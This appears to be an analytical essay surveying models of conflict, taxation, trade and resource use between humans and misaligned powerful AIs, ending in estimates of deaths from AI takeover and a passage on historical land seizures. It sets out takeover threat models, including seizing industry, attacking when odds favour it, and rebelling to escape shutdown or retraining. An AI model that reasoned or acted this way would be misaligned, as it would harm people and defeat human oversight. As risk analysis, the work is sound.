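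B would like to tell A that its cost is only $5, but it would want to say the same if its cost were $40, so A has no reason to believe it. To convince A, B has to do something that a weaker or less willing opponent would avoid, such as mobilising its army, which can itself raise the risk of war. In Fearon's other main explanation, the sides can find a good deal but cannot trust each other to keep it, for instance because one of them is growing stronger.

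### War between people and AIs

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies this model to AIs that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason strategically, and are about as powerful as humanity. In one example, a war destroys 20% of the resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each can then expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer any split that gives each side more than that. Goldstein still thinks war between people and AIs would be relatively likely, because the common reasons for failing to agree would be unusually strong.

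Much of his case is about a lack of information. We can infer little from an AI's test score about how it would do in a war. Neither side would have fought such a war before, and the weapons could be new and mainly digital. Biological and chemical weapons might not harm an AI. People have a limited understanding of how AIs reach decisions, and AIs often behave unexpectedly in unfamiliar situations.

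Two sides could agree on the odds of a war even if both found it equally hard to predict. Goldstein argues that AIs and people may not agree, because they may analyse the same evidence in different ways and people are likely to be overconfident. Someone who can only imagine an AI as a docile servant will put humanity's chances of winning close to 100% and see nothing to negotiate. This seems the strongest part of the argument, because only one side has to be badly wrong for it to hold. An AI that knew it was stronger could try to prove it, but a demonstration might have to do real damage to convince anyone, and it would give people time to prepare.

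Goldstein also expects that a war would be hard to limit once it has begun. Human enemies have often held back from using gas or nuclear weapons because each side expected the other to do the same. He represents this as a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these numbers, holding back is the better choice only if a side thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Two countries that both have cities and civilians can find obvious limits to respect. AIs may have no cities or civilians of their own, and their data centres may be inside human cities. Goldstein suggests several remedies, including better measurement of what AIs can do and giving AIs their own territory, such as Antarctica.

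He adds a third worry, that AIs would keep growing stronger and so could not make believable promises. But he deliberately leaves out AIs that are far stronger than people. He writes that models of strategic conflict do not apply to "humans who step on ant-hills", because the stronger side loses less by fighting as the power gap grows. His analysis therefore covers a period, possibly short, when AIs are strong enough to fight but weak enough that they could lose something by fighting.

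### Deals that leave people worse off

A deal can be better than war for both sides and still be a disaster for one of them. In the bargaining model, the alternative to a deal is fighting, and people fighting a much stronger opponent would get very little. They could therefore be right to accept a deal in which they lose nearly everything they have now.

Combining Fearon's model with the contest in which both sides choose their spending shows how bad the deals get for people. People start with 100 units. The table gives the range they could keep under deals that both sides prefer to fighting, first when the AI has no other source and then when it can get as much as it likes from an asteroid at 0.2 per unit.

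| Power gap (θ) | People keep, no other source | People keep, AI has an asteroid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 to 75 | 69 to 97 |
| 4 | 4 to 36 | 31 to 80 |
| 25 | 0.1 to 7.5 | 3 to 31 |
| 100 | 0.01 to 2 | 0.2 to 9 |

The asteroid helps people at every power gap. But even with it, people facing an AI a hundred times as effective as they are could keep at most 9 of their 100 units, compared with at most 2 without it. If the 100 units were all the land on Earth, eight billion people living as densely as people do in Bangladesh would need about 4 units, so 2 would not be enough.

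People might also get much less than the top of the range. In Fearon's simplest version, one side takes what it wants and the other can only accept this or fight. If the first side knows exactly how much the other would accept losing, it takes that much. An AI in this position would leave people with the lowest figure in each range, which is no better for them than going to war.

Shares of a fixed stock leave out the possibility that the AI could pay people with something new. Residents who gave up their ore for a tenth of what the asteroid produced might end up richer than before. Whether an AI would gain by trading with people or taxing them depends on what they could produce for it. But the threat of fighting could get them at most the resources the AI would use up in defeating them, and in these examples that amount falls towards zero as the power gap widens.

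## Models in which the stronger side trades, taxes or leaves people alone

An AI that robbed or killed people would lose whatever they would have produced later. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) asks when that loss would restrain an AI that is indifferent to people and wants the zinc they own. He sets out four games, and people have fewer defences in each than in the one before.

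### Punishment and escape

In the first game, the AI either buys the zinc or steals it, and people can still punish theft, perhaps by fining the AI or cutting its electricity. Suppose the AI gains 40 by buying and 100 by getting away with theft, but loses 20 if people punish it, and that people lose 50 from the theft. If they lose 30 by punishing the AI, they will do it, and an AI that foresees this buys the zinc. If they lose 70 by punishing it, they would rather put up with the theft, so the AI steals. Thompson notes that people might sensibly tolerate some theft, as societies tolerate some crime because perfect policing would cost too much. The game has only one round, so it leaves out the possibility that a government expecting more thefts would punish the first one even at a loss, to discourage the rest.

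In the second game the AI is too strong for people to punish, but it has equally strong rivals nearby, each controlling its own area. People can move part of their zinc production to a rival's area. The AI can take everything, which makes people leave for good, or it can skim, taking little enough that they stay. Thompson likens this to Charles Tiebout's 1956 theory of local government, in which residents choose between towns by moving.

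People gain by fleeing to a rival AI only if it takes less than the one they left. Thompson suggests that a rival might need less zinc or be more benevolent, but he assumes this rather than deriving it, and he accepts that people would have nowhere to go if the AIs colluded. People who flee can take their skills and some of their machines but not the ore under their city, so an AI that wanted the ore might prefer that they leave.

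### Taxing people who cannot leave

In the third game, one AI rules everyone and nobody can escape, but the AI can still do better by taxing people every year than by taking everything at once. Thompson takes this argument from the economist Mancur Olson, who came to it while reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s (*Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, 1993). Feng taxed people heavily but also defeated a roving bandit called White Wolf. Most people in Feng's territory seem to have preferred him to the roving bandits, although he stole from them continuously.

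Olson explains this by what each kind of thief stands to gain. A roving bandit soon moves on, so he has no reason to leave anything behind. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out collects more over time if people have a reason to work. Olson calls this stake in the whole society's output an encompassing interest. It can even lead him to spend money on his subjects. If he receives a third of any increase in their income, he gains by paying for roads or policing as long as each extra dollar he spends raises their income by more than three dollars.

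The same interest limits the tax, but only slightly. Suppose people would produce 160 units a year untaxed, and their output falls steadily to zero as the tax rate rises to 100%.

| Tax rate | Output | Tax collected | People keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 160 | 0 | 160 |
| 25% | 120 | 30 | 90 |
| 50% | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| 75% | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The AI would choose 50%, because any higher rate brings in less. People would keep 40 units, a quarter of what they would have without the AI.

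Whether the AI taxes at all depends on its patience, δ, which is the value to it today of one unit that arrives a year from now. Let *S* be the gain from taking everything once, *T* the yearly tax, and *s* the smaller amount it could take in each year after a theft, when people have lost their tools and their reason to work. Tax collected every year from now on is worth *T* + δ*T* + δ²*T* and so on, which adds up to *T*/(1 − δ). Theft is worth *S* now and *s* in every later year. The AI therefore taxes if

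```
T / (1 − δ)  ≥  S + δs / (1 − δ)
```

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

```
δ(S − s)  ≥  S − T
```

The left side is the discounted value of the output that theft would destroy, and the right side is what the AI gives up this year by taxing instead of stealing. The same condition applies to skimming in the second game. If *S* is 100, *T* is 40 and *s* is 5, the AI taxes if δ is at least 60/95, or about 0.63.

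Thompson expects an AI to pass this test easily, because it has no natural lifespan and can keep backups, so most of its existence lies in the future. But a ruler who could live forever may still expect to lose power soon. Olson notes that an autocrat who cares only about the coming year gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it would yield in that year. An AI that expected its makers to replace it soon, or a rival to overtake it, would have the same incentive.

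Fast growth would also give a secure AI a reason to hurry. If it could double its metal every year by building factories, a unit of metal now would be worth two next year. Its δ would effectively be 0.5, and it would take everything. In this example, taxing is better for the AI only while its other investments grow by less than about 58% a year. Such growth could not continue forever, but the AI would already have taken everything by the time it slowed.

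*Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that Olson treats the settled bandit as something like a profit-maximiser, and cites Stalin and Mao as rulers who don't fit. An AI that wanted only resources might fit Olson's assumption better than they did. If it also feared people, it might accept fewer resources to be rid of them.

An AI that found people worth taxing could still treat them very badly. Thompson regards slavery as a version of this third game. A patient AI that owned people would give them food, healthcare and education to the extent that these raised their output, and would avoid torture that reduced it.

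### Payment for goods that do not yet exist

In the fourth game the AI has only one opportunity to take from people, so it has no interest in what they will produce later. People respond by producing only enough to live on, which leaves almost nothing to steal. If the AI wants more zinc than that, it has to pay in advance and wait. Suppose the zinc is worth 40 to the AI, and it could earn 20 by ignoring people and doing something else. It will pay if it values a unit received after the wait at least as much as half a unit now. A less patient AI ignores people, who stay poor but keep what they have.

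This game is based on a historical case that Leeson (2007) studied in *Trading with Bandits*, using the reports of about 20 European travellers to west central Africa in the later nineteenth century. Caravans, often of 70 or 80 people, came inland to obtain ivory, rubber and beeswax from villages. They controlled the supply of guns and could carry off stolen goods faster than villagers could follow. The villagers kept their stocks low and took cloth, alcohol or tobacco on credit, collecting the ivory or rubber they owed afterwards, sometimes over years. A caravan that had paid in advance had a reason to keep its debtors alive and protect them from other caravans.

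The credit arrangement worked because rubber stayed in the forest until someone collected it. Leeson reports that it was much less effective against traders who wanted slaves, since villagers could not keep themselves out of reach in the same way. Travellers rarely mentioned such credit in the first half of the century, when slaves were a more important export, but mentioned it often in the second half.

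An AI could not steal new designs or software that people had not yet made. But ore and land already exist, so people could not protect them by refusing to work. The caravans also moved on, while a superintelligence might stay and force people to produce. That would put people back in the third game, and the AI would not need to pay in advance.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot credibly punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is impatient, so a large power gap is not enough by itself. But in all four games, the people's zinc is worth having, and the AI cannot produce more zinc by getting rid of them.

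### Replacing people on the same land

We can extend Thompson's third game by letting the AI take everything people have, remove them, and fill the land with machines that earn it *R* every year after that. *R* then replaces *s* in the earlier condition, so the AI taxes people only if δ(*S* − *R*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

| Yearly earnings from the land without people (*R*) | Patience needed for the AI to tax people |
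|---|---|
| No such option | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.75 |
| 30 | 0.86 |
| 39 | 0.98 |
| 40 or more | It never taxes them |

With *R* at 30, machines bring in less than the tax, but the AI also gets the 100 units it seizes at the start, so it prefers taxing only if it is fairly patient. Once *R* exceeds *T*, replacing people brings in more both now and later, so even a patient AI would replace them.

Patience can even make people worse off if the machines require a large investment. Suppose they take 80 units to install and then produce 50 a year. An AI with δ below 0.63 robs people and leaves the land alone. Between 0.63 and about 0.67, it taxes them. Above about 0.67, it replaces them with machines, because it is patient enough to wait for the machines to make up the 80 units.

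Olson compares the settled bandit to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle. A rancher who could earn more by covering the land with solar panels would have a reason to sell the herd. Olson also says hunter-gatherers had little reason to keep slaves, because captives could not produce enough beyond their own needs to be worth guarding. A stronger group with no reason to enslave people could still have a reason to take their land.

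A stronger AI would probably have a higher *R*, because it could build better machines. It could also raise *T* by giving people better tools, but people would still need food and housing, and there would be a limit to how fast they could work. The AI might tax people for decades, then replace them when *R* passed *T*. Sunlight and metal in space would help people only if the AI had a better use for its machines there.

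### Comparative advantage and the cost of staying alive

Thompson thinks human output would remain valuable because of comparative advantage, the principle that someone can gain by trading even with a partner who is worse at everything. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, give the example of Alice, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. Alice could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, while Betty, an accountant, would need an hour and charge $300. Doing the return herself would cost Alice $500 in lost work, so she hires Betty. Thompson suggests that an AI might similarly leave zinc production to people and use its computing power for interstellar engineering.

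The principle does not determine how high the wage will be. Suppose a technician and a robot can each look after a group of servers for a day. The robot uses 10 kilowatt-hours of energy. The technician needs 50, counting the energy it takes to grow food and heat a home. If the AI is short of energy, it will pay the technician at most 10 kilowatt-hours, which is less than the technician needs to live.

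The result changes if the AI is short of computer chips instead. Suppose the chips that control the robot could otherwise do work worth 200 kilowatt-hours to the AI. It would then gain by giving the technician anything up to 210 kilowatt-hours. Salib and Goldstein themselves argue that trade could last a very long time if AIs remain short of something that people don't need, such as chips. They expect AIs that are short of energy to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

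Chips may not remain scarce for long, since an AI with enough energy and material could make more. Land and energy seem more likely to limit it in the long run, at least on Earth. An AI that collected large amounts of unclaimed sunlight in space would have less need for the energy people use on Earth, so access to space could make theft less attractive and human labour worth paying for.

A worker with a comparative advantage can still be replaced if it costs too much to keep, as happened to horses. Horses kept a comparative advantage after cars and tractors arrived, because there were still tasks at which they were only slightly worse than machines. But a horse needs feed and pasture, and for most jobs its work was no longer worth enough to cover their cost. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from about 25 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960.

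Unlike people, horses owned nothing. If AIs respected property, a person whose wage would not buy food could still live on rent from land or income from shares. Comparative advantage does not guarantee that AIs would respect property, either. It shows that trading with someone can be better than not dealing with them at all, but an AI strong enough to take Betty's house would also compare trading with robbing her.

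### Growing rich within the law

Some people who expect AIs to respect property argue that AIs would gain more by accumulating wealth lawfully than by taking it. An AI that could own property might sell its work, invest the income and buy what it wanted. An AI much more capable than people would earn much more than they do. A takeover could fail, and someone might discover the plan before it began, especially if the AI needed allies. AIs would also depend on stable laws for their own long-term plans. Each generation of AIs could expect newer ones to surpass it, so it would have a reason to oppose any rule that let the more capable rob the less capable. In this picture, people live comfortably on their savings and pensions while AIs do most of the work.

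Current law gives AIs no such opportunity. Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI with goals its owner dislikes has little to lose by rebelling, because the owner may delete or reprogram it and confiscate anything it earns.

| | People leave the AI alone | People attack |
|---|---|---|
| **AI leaves people alone** | 3,000 each | AI 0, people 5,000 |
| **AI attacks** | AI 5,000, people 0 | 1,000 each |

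Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does, so both attack and each ends up with 1,000 instead of 3,000. For people, attacking includes shutting down or retraining the AI. The model covers moderately powerful AIs, which could escape human control or defeat people but could also lose.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving such AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations already can. They doubt that a right not to be switched off would be enough by itself, partly because people would be tempted to withdraw it as AIs became stronger. They rely on many small deals, such as computing power in exchange for a vaccine, rather than one great treaty, because no court would be left to enforce a treaty after a successful attack. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 trades each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could get from a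 surprise attack.

That total ignores discounting. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that discounting would generally just mean that more trades were needed. But an endless series of trades worth 3 has a present value of 3/(1 − δ), where δ is now the patience from one trade to the next. This exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. Below that, no number of trades is enough. If the two sides trade every day, this threshold corresponds to a yearly δ of about 0.80, but if they trade once a year, the AI would have to be almost perfectly patient. Salib and Goldstein describe their numbers as schematic, so the exact threshold matters less than the comparison between the steady gain from trade and how much an attacker could seize.

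Fear of attack can also stop the two sides from trading. Even when trade is worth more than 5,000 to each side, a side that expects an attack does better by attacking, because it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. If trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side does better by trading only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to trade. If trade is worth 10,000, that threshold falls to about 17%. Clear legal rights might help by giving each side a reason to expect peace from the other.

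Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade has reduced conflict between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious violence, and in a randomised experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings make the proposal more plausible for AIs that need something from people, but they don't show what one side would do once it no longer needed the other's work.

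Salib and Goldstein accept that trading resources would protect people only until the resources had changed hands. After that, people would be protected only if their labour was valuable to AIs. They also accept that an AI able to overpower humanity reliably might need nothing from people. An AI could obey the law while it was weak, use its growing wealth to become stronger, and stop obeying it when it no longer had to. Stronger powers have often bought land before they began to seize it. Salib and Goldstein would try to slow such a change by denying AIs any right to improve or copy themselves freely, or to keep their activities private, but these limits would work only if people could enforce them.

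The argument about obsolete AIs has a similar gap. AIs might want a rule that protects older AIs but not people, just as human societies have protected the property of some groups while taking it from others. People would be safe only if AIs found it difficult or dangerous to treat older AIs and people differently.

AIs could also hurt people by acquiring resources lawfully. AIs that could use land and energy very productively would bid up the prices of both. Landowners could become rich by renting to AIs, but people without land might not earn enough to pay the same rents.

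## Physical estimates of what Earth is worth and what sparing it costs

The models of fighting and trade used invented numbers for what an AI would gain from people's resources. Physics provides some real numbers, but most apply to an AI that already operates in space. To get there, an AI would first need rockets, chips and power stations from Earth, where companies and governments own nearly all of them. So even an AI that only wanted asteroids would have to start with things people own.

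### The first factories belong to people

An AI could buy what it needed with money it had earned. It could borrow resources, for instance by running on computers that its developer rents, with or without the developer's knowledge. Or it could seize factories and power stations. How much time seizing them would save depends on how fast the AI's own industry could grow otherwise.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast an economy run by AIs could grow, using US government tables of what each industry buys from every other. The estimate assumes AIs that can do any job people do, including operating robots, but no other new technology. If such an economy put all its output into building more machines, its output would double about once a year. Today's economy can't grow that fast because it doesn't have the workers to staff the extra factories. Trammell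 and Korinek, using economic growth theory, also find that growth would rise dramatically if machines could copy themselves.

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's longer series, gives a shorter doubling time of four to eight months, partly because it assumes an economy without offices, with cheaper machines that wear out sooner and a return to older methods that use more labour and less equipment.

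The start would be slower. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?*, robot production now doubles about every three years and cannot grow much faster until new factories open. Binder expects the first doubling of electricity generation to take about four years, and a later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that energy production is the tightest bottleneck with current technology. An AI in a hurry might therefore want a city's power station more than the ore under the city.

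People would still be useful during this period. *The Industrial Explosion*, another study of automated growth, estimates that human workers directed by AI could raise physical output about tenfold before robots took over. Workers would be about twice as productive, organisations would run about three times as well, and about twice as many people would do manual work. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so factories might employ more people for a while. An AI with enough money could also bid for machinery and workers, without using force.

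Seizing industry would save an AI some of the time it takes to grow. If it owns 1% of the world's industry, seizing the rest would give it 100 times as much, which it could otherwise reach by doubling its own industry 6.6 times.

| AI's share of industry at the start | Time saved if industry doubles yearly | Time saved if it doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 years | 5 years |
| 1% | 6.6 years | 3.3 years |
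| 10% | 3.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 50% | 1 year | 6 months |

These figures are probably too high, because they assume that the AI captures every factory undamaged and can run it without people. If fighting destroyed half of all industry, including the AI's own, the AI would gain one fewer doubling in each row, and an AI that started with half of everything would gain nothing. A few years could still be decisive for an AI that expected its makers to shut it down, but would matter much less to one that was already secure.

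Fast growth on Earth would soon harm people even if the AI paid for everything. Binder notes that the climate would limit how much coal and gas a growing economy could burn, and that using solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants instead would make the doubling time closer to two years than one. Heat would also limit growth. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) puts humanity's power use at about 12 trillion watts. Ten doublings would multiply this by about 1,000, to roughly a tenth of the sunlight that Earth absorbs.

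A planet gives off heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so 10% more heat would warm Earth by about 2.4%, or 7°C. Solar panels on the ground would add much less heat than nuclear plants, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. But an AI whose industry doubled every year would still have a strong reason to move much of that industry into space within about a decade.

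### What Earth has and what lies beyond it

The table compares what is on Earth with what is elsewhere in the solar system. The last column gives the average energy, in millions of joules (MJ), needed to lift each kilogram of a body away from the rest of it.

| Source | Amount | Energy to take it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts | – |
| Total output of the Sun | 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts | – |
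| Energy stored in living things | 10²² to 10²³ joules | – |
| Earth | 5.97 × 10²⁴ kg | 37 MJ per kg |
| Mercury | 3.30 × 10²³ kg | 5 MJ per kg |
| Main asteroid belt | about 2.4 × 10²¹ kg | under 0.1 MJ per kg |

The energy in living things can be estimated from their mass, which *IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres* (2008) puts between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ kilograms. At roughly 10 MJ per kilogram, about the same as damp wood, they contain 10²² to 10²³ joules. Earth receives that much energy from sunlight in 16 hours to a week, and the Sun emits that much in less than a thousandth of a second.

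The figures for Earth and Mercury come from the formula 3*GM*/5*R*, where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* is the planet's mass and *R* is its radius. The first kilogram to leave Earth's surface needs about 63 MJ, but later ones need less because less of the planet is left to pull them back. Almost any asteroid is easier to take apart than a planet, but the AI has to reach it first.

At 37 MJ per kilogram, taking Earth apart would require as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches it in about 40 million years. The Sun's whole output would supply that energy in a week, and enough to take Mercury apart in about 80 minutes. Most of Earth's mass would therefore be of little use to an AI that was just starting out, but easy to get for one that had already surrounded the Sun with collectors.

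How much Earth would add depends on what the AI was short of. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. But it makes up about half the mass of the four rocky planets, going by the figures in *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021), so an AI that needed iron or silicon might find it valuable. *On Eating the Sun* discusses using the Sun's matter, which is the vast majority of the mass within four light years. The Sun is about 330,000 times as heavy as Earth, so an AI that could use the Sun's matter for everything would gain little by adding Earth.

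### Collecting the Sun's output

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes how a civilisation could collect nearly all the Sun's light without using Earth's mass. The civilisation would use material from Mercury to build a Dyson swarm, a cloud of separate collectors orbiting the Sun. Large, light mirrors would focus sunlight on engines or solar cells. Half of Mercury's mass would be enough to cover a sphere as wide as the planet's orbit with iron mirrors half a millimetre thick.

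The plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury, which would receive about 9 billion watts of sunlight. A third of this becomes usable power, and a tenth of that goes to lifting material off the planet. At 9 MJ per kilogram, this is enough to lift about 33 kilograms a second, or 5 billion kilograms in five years. If half of the material becomes mirrors weighing 4 kilograms per square metre, the first square kilometre would produce about 670 more. The new collectors then power the next round, and after about six rounds they would surround the Sun.

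Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that dismantling Mercury would take 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four. The swarm grows so much in each round that starting with more panels would save little time. An AI that seized enough industry on Earth to begin with 670 square kilometres of panels instead of one would finish only about five years sooner.

The blogger thequantummilkman criticises the plan in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, and heat does seem to be a serious problem for it. If the nine tenths of the power not used to lift material all turned into heat on Mercury, the surface would have to be hotter than the Sun's to shed that heat during the plan's last four years. If the surface had to stay at or below about 700°C, removing the whole planet would take more than 100,000 years.

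An AI could get around this by doing more of the processing in space, where it could spread the heat over a larger area, and by making the mirrors thinner. Armstrong and Sandberg expect a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held up by stiffer struts. The film would take only about a thousandth of Mercury's mass, or a seventh of the asteroid belt's. Lifting that much from Mercury at the same temperature would take about two centuries. So the 31-year estimate may be much too optimistic, but an AI would still have more than enough unclaimed matter to collect the Sun's light.

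Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that, once the swarm was complete, six hours of the Sun's output could launch probes at 80% of the speed of light towards every galaxy they could reach. They assume each probe carries a 30-gram machine that can copy itself when it arrives. If the machine had to weigh 500 tonnes, which they treat as an upper limit, the launches would need 11,400 years of the Sun's output.

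### Leaving a gap for Earth

A complete swarm would leave Earth in the dark. Yudkowsky estimates that an AI could avoid this by giving up about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light. At Earth's distance, *d*, the light has spread over a sphere with an area of 4π*d*². Earth blocks a disc with an area of π*R*², where *R* is its radius. The share it blocks is

```
πR² / 4πd²  =  (R / 2d)²  =  (6.4 × 10⁶ m / 3.0 × 10¹¹ m)²  ≈  4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰
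```

But Earth moves. The collectors would have to get out of the way as it passed, which would require engines and careful steering, or the AI would have to leave a gap along Earth's whole orbit. That gap is a band of length 2π*d* and width 2*R*, so its share of the sphere is

```
(2πd × 2R) / 4πd²  =  R / d  ≈  4 × 10⁻⁵
```

This is more than 90,000 times Yudkowsky's figure, though still only one part in about 23,000.

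Both calculations treat the Sun as a point, but it is about 109 times as wide as Earth. Light heading for Earth from the Sun's edges would cross Mercury's orbit well outside the narrow band. To let all of it through, collectors there would have to leave open a band covering about 0.7% of the sphere. Most of the light passing through would miss Earth, so the AI could catch it with more collectors farther out. Yudkowsky's figure is still the smallest possible loss, but achieving it would take extra engineering.

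An AI could also enclose the Sun completely and light Earth with lamps. Keeping people alive without preserving the planet might take much less energy. Yudkowsky points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, which comes to 800 billion watts for everyone. That is about five millionths of the sunlight reaching Earth, although growing food takes far more energy than the food contains.

### The cost of waiting

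Leaving a little of the Sun's light for Earth would barely delay an AI that also wanted other galaxies. If launching its probes took six hours of the Sun's output, losing 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of that output would delay them by about ten millionths of a second, and losing 0.7% would delay them by less than three minutes. Protecting Earth while building the swarm could slow the AI much more, for example if it had to limit pollution and heat.

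The delay cost, what an agent loses by expanding later than it could have, comes partly from the expansion of the universe. Distant galaxies are moving out of reach, so a probe that leaves later can get to fewer of them. Ord calculates that light leaving Earth now could eventually reach anything within 16.5 billion light years, measured by where things are today. That radius shrinks by about one light year each year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share lost each year is

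```
3 × (1 / 16.5 billion)  ≈  1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰
```

or about one part in 5.5 billion. Ord rounds this to one in 5 billion, which comes to about three galaxies a year out of 20 billion. The share is nearly the same for probes that travel more slowly than light. Waiting a million years loses about 0.02% of the galaxies, and waiting a billion years loses about 20%.

Ord points out that a year's delay would be worthwhile for human civilisation if it improved the chance of future success by one part in 5 billion. The same reasoning applies to a patient AI deciding whether to fight. If attacking people would save it a year but add more than a 1 in 5 billion chance of losing everything, it should wait. It should attack if leaving people alone were more dangerous than that, perhaps because they might build a rival.

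The lost galaxies are all that an AI loses by waiting only if it values later gains as much as immediate ones. An AI that discounts the future by 5% a year would lose 0.4% of the value of its gains by waiting a month, nearly 300 million times the share of galaxies lost in that time. Such an AI would care little about galaxies that take millions of years to reach, but it might place a high value on the nearest power station. An AI racing against others could also lose a lot by waiting a month, however patient it was.

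### Whether an AI would pay a tiny cost

By sparing people, then, a patient AI would give up only a tiny share of the resources it could eventually have. The dispute is about what this implies. Soares suggests in *But why would the AI kill us?* that burning living things for energy, as well as using the Sun, could let an indifferent AI's probes leave sooner and reach more galaxies.

That gain would probably be very small. Living things hold at most about as much energy as Earth receives from the sun in a week, so an AI already using energy at that rate would save at most about a week by burning them. If it started a week later, it would lose about one part in 290 billion of the galaxies it could reach. The same energy would last longer for an AI using less power, but an early AI would probably be short of power stations rather than fuel. Even so, an AI that cares nothing about people would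 have no reason to turn down a small gain.

Yudkowsky makes the same point about sunlight with an analogy. Bernard Arnault has about $170 billion, and 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of that, the share of the Sun's light that reaches Earth, is $77. Arnault could easily spare $77, but this does not mean he will send it to anyone who asks. Even if he gave $77 to causes at random, he would run out before funding three billion of them, and there are many more possible causes than that. An AI would likewise need a reason to use its resources on people.

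An AI that was content with a few gigawatts would not need to block the Sun. Yudkowsky doubts that this would protect us, because an AI that wanted so little would not be the most profitable kind to build, and companies would train more ambitious ones. If several AIs existed, a single one that wanted all the sunlight and had the power to collect it would be enough to block the Sun.

Replying to Soares in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guesses that killing people would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. Most of this gain comes from avoiding the delay of keeping Earth livable, which he expects to be closer to a month than a year. A month's delay loses about one part in 66 billion of the reachable galaxies, which is within his range. He concludes that even a very slight preference for or against people would affect the AI's decision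 more than the resources would.

He also thinks slight preferences are likely. A trillionth of what humanity produces is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that to protect the environment and to avoid killing people they mostly don't care about. An AI might pick up a similar concern in training. It might also spare people because it expected to gain from cooperating with other powerful beings that cared about them. Another commenter adds that guarding people closely enough to stop them from causing trouble would take few resources compared with keeping them alive.

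Soares answers that his post is only about a completely indifferent AI, and that he thinks an AI is moderately likely to care a little about something like humans. But it might satisfy that preference with something other than us. People who protect nature might also change it to suit their tastes, for example by ending the suffering of wild animals. An AI might similarly replace humanity with an altered version it liked better, and Soares would count that as killing us.

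The two sides therefore disagree less about physics than they seem to. They disagree mostly about what AIs would want, which physical estimates can't settle. Soares and Yudkowsky are right that a completely indifferent AI would have a reason not to spare people even if sparing them meant giving up very little. Christiano's figures suggest that an AI would spare people if it cared even slightly about them as they are and was patient and secure.

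An AI's slight concern for people would also do little to help them while it was still trying to take over. Christiano thinks weak AIs might kill many people to win, or carry out threats to make others give in. He thinks such tactics, conflict between AIs, and AIs with unusual or impatient goals are each more likely to cause mass deaths than a completely indifferent AI that kills people for resources.

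### Estimates of how many people would die

In the 2025 Redwood Research notes on deaths from takeover, Ryan Greenblatt uses these considerations to estimate what would happen if misaligned AIs (ones that go badly against their developers' intentions) took over. He estimates that about half of all people would die on average, and that the chance of human extinction would be about 25%.

He begins with deaths from industrial expansion. He guesses there is an 85% chance that an AI would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive, either because it cared or because someone rewarded it. He gives a 20% chance that this would not be enough, for example because the AI was impatient or in a race with others. That leaves about a 70% chance that a small motivation exists and is enough. He then adjusts for the possibility that the AI cares more than slightly, or does not want to expand quickly.

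| Cause of death | Greenblatt's estimate of deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | About 30% of people on average | 15% |
| AIs that want to kill people | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | About 25% of people on average | 5% |

His three figures for extinction add up to a chance of roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds another 25% or so and brings the average death toll to about half of all people. Most of the extinction risk comes from expansion. Without it, his other two figures would give a chance of about 9%.

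These numbers are judgements about events that nobody has observed, and Greenblatt calls his notes "pretty low-effort" and the subject very speculative. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he first gave a 50% chance that AIs that had taken over would kill more than 99% of people, and later lowered it to perhaps 20%.

The result depends heavily on the first guess, an 85% chance that an AI would care at least a little. One reader who replied to the Redwood Research notes accepted the basic argument but put that chance at no more than 10–15%. With that figure, the chance that a small motivation exists and is enough falls from about 70% to about 10%, although the resources needed to spare Earth stay the same.

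Another reader estimated that a takeover would kill about 89% of people on average. This reader objected mainly that people would not passively let an AI's industry kill them. If the oceans were about to boil, people would fight desperately, and the AI would have to give up or wipe them out. Deaths would therefore be either few or nearly total, much as most air accidents kill nobody and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

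The objection is strongest if people can still threaten the AI. An AI that could guard everyone with a trillionth of its resources would not have to kill those who resisted, so it could move people into shelters and still let the oceans boil.

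## Land in North America, first bought and later seized

Between the 1780s and the 1880s, the United States acquired most of its present territory from the Indigenous nations who lived there. At first it bought land through treaties, and later it took land through orders and laws that the nations had not agreed to. The United States was dealing with Indigenous nations throughout, but the power gap between them widened, so the case is a rough test of the idea that a stronger side pays for resources only while fighting for them is expensive.

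### When buying cost less than fighting

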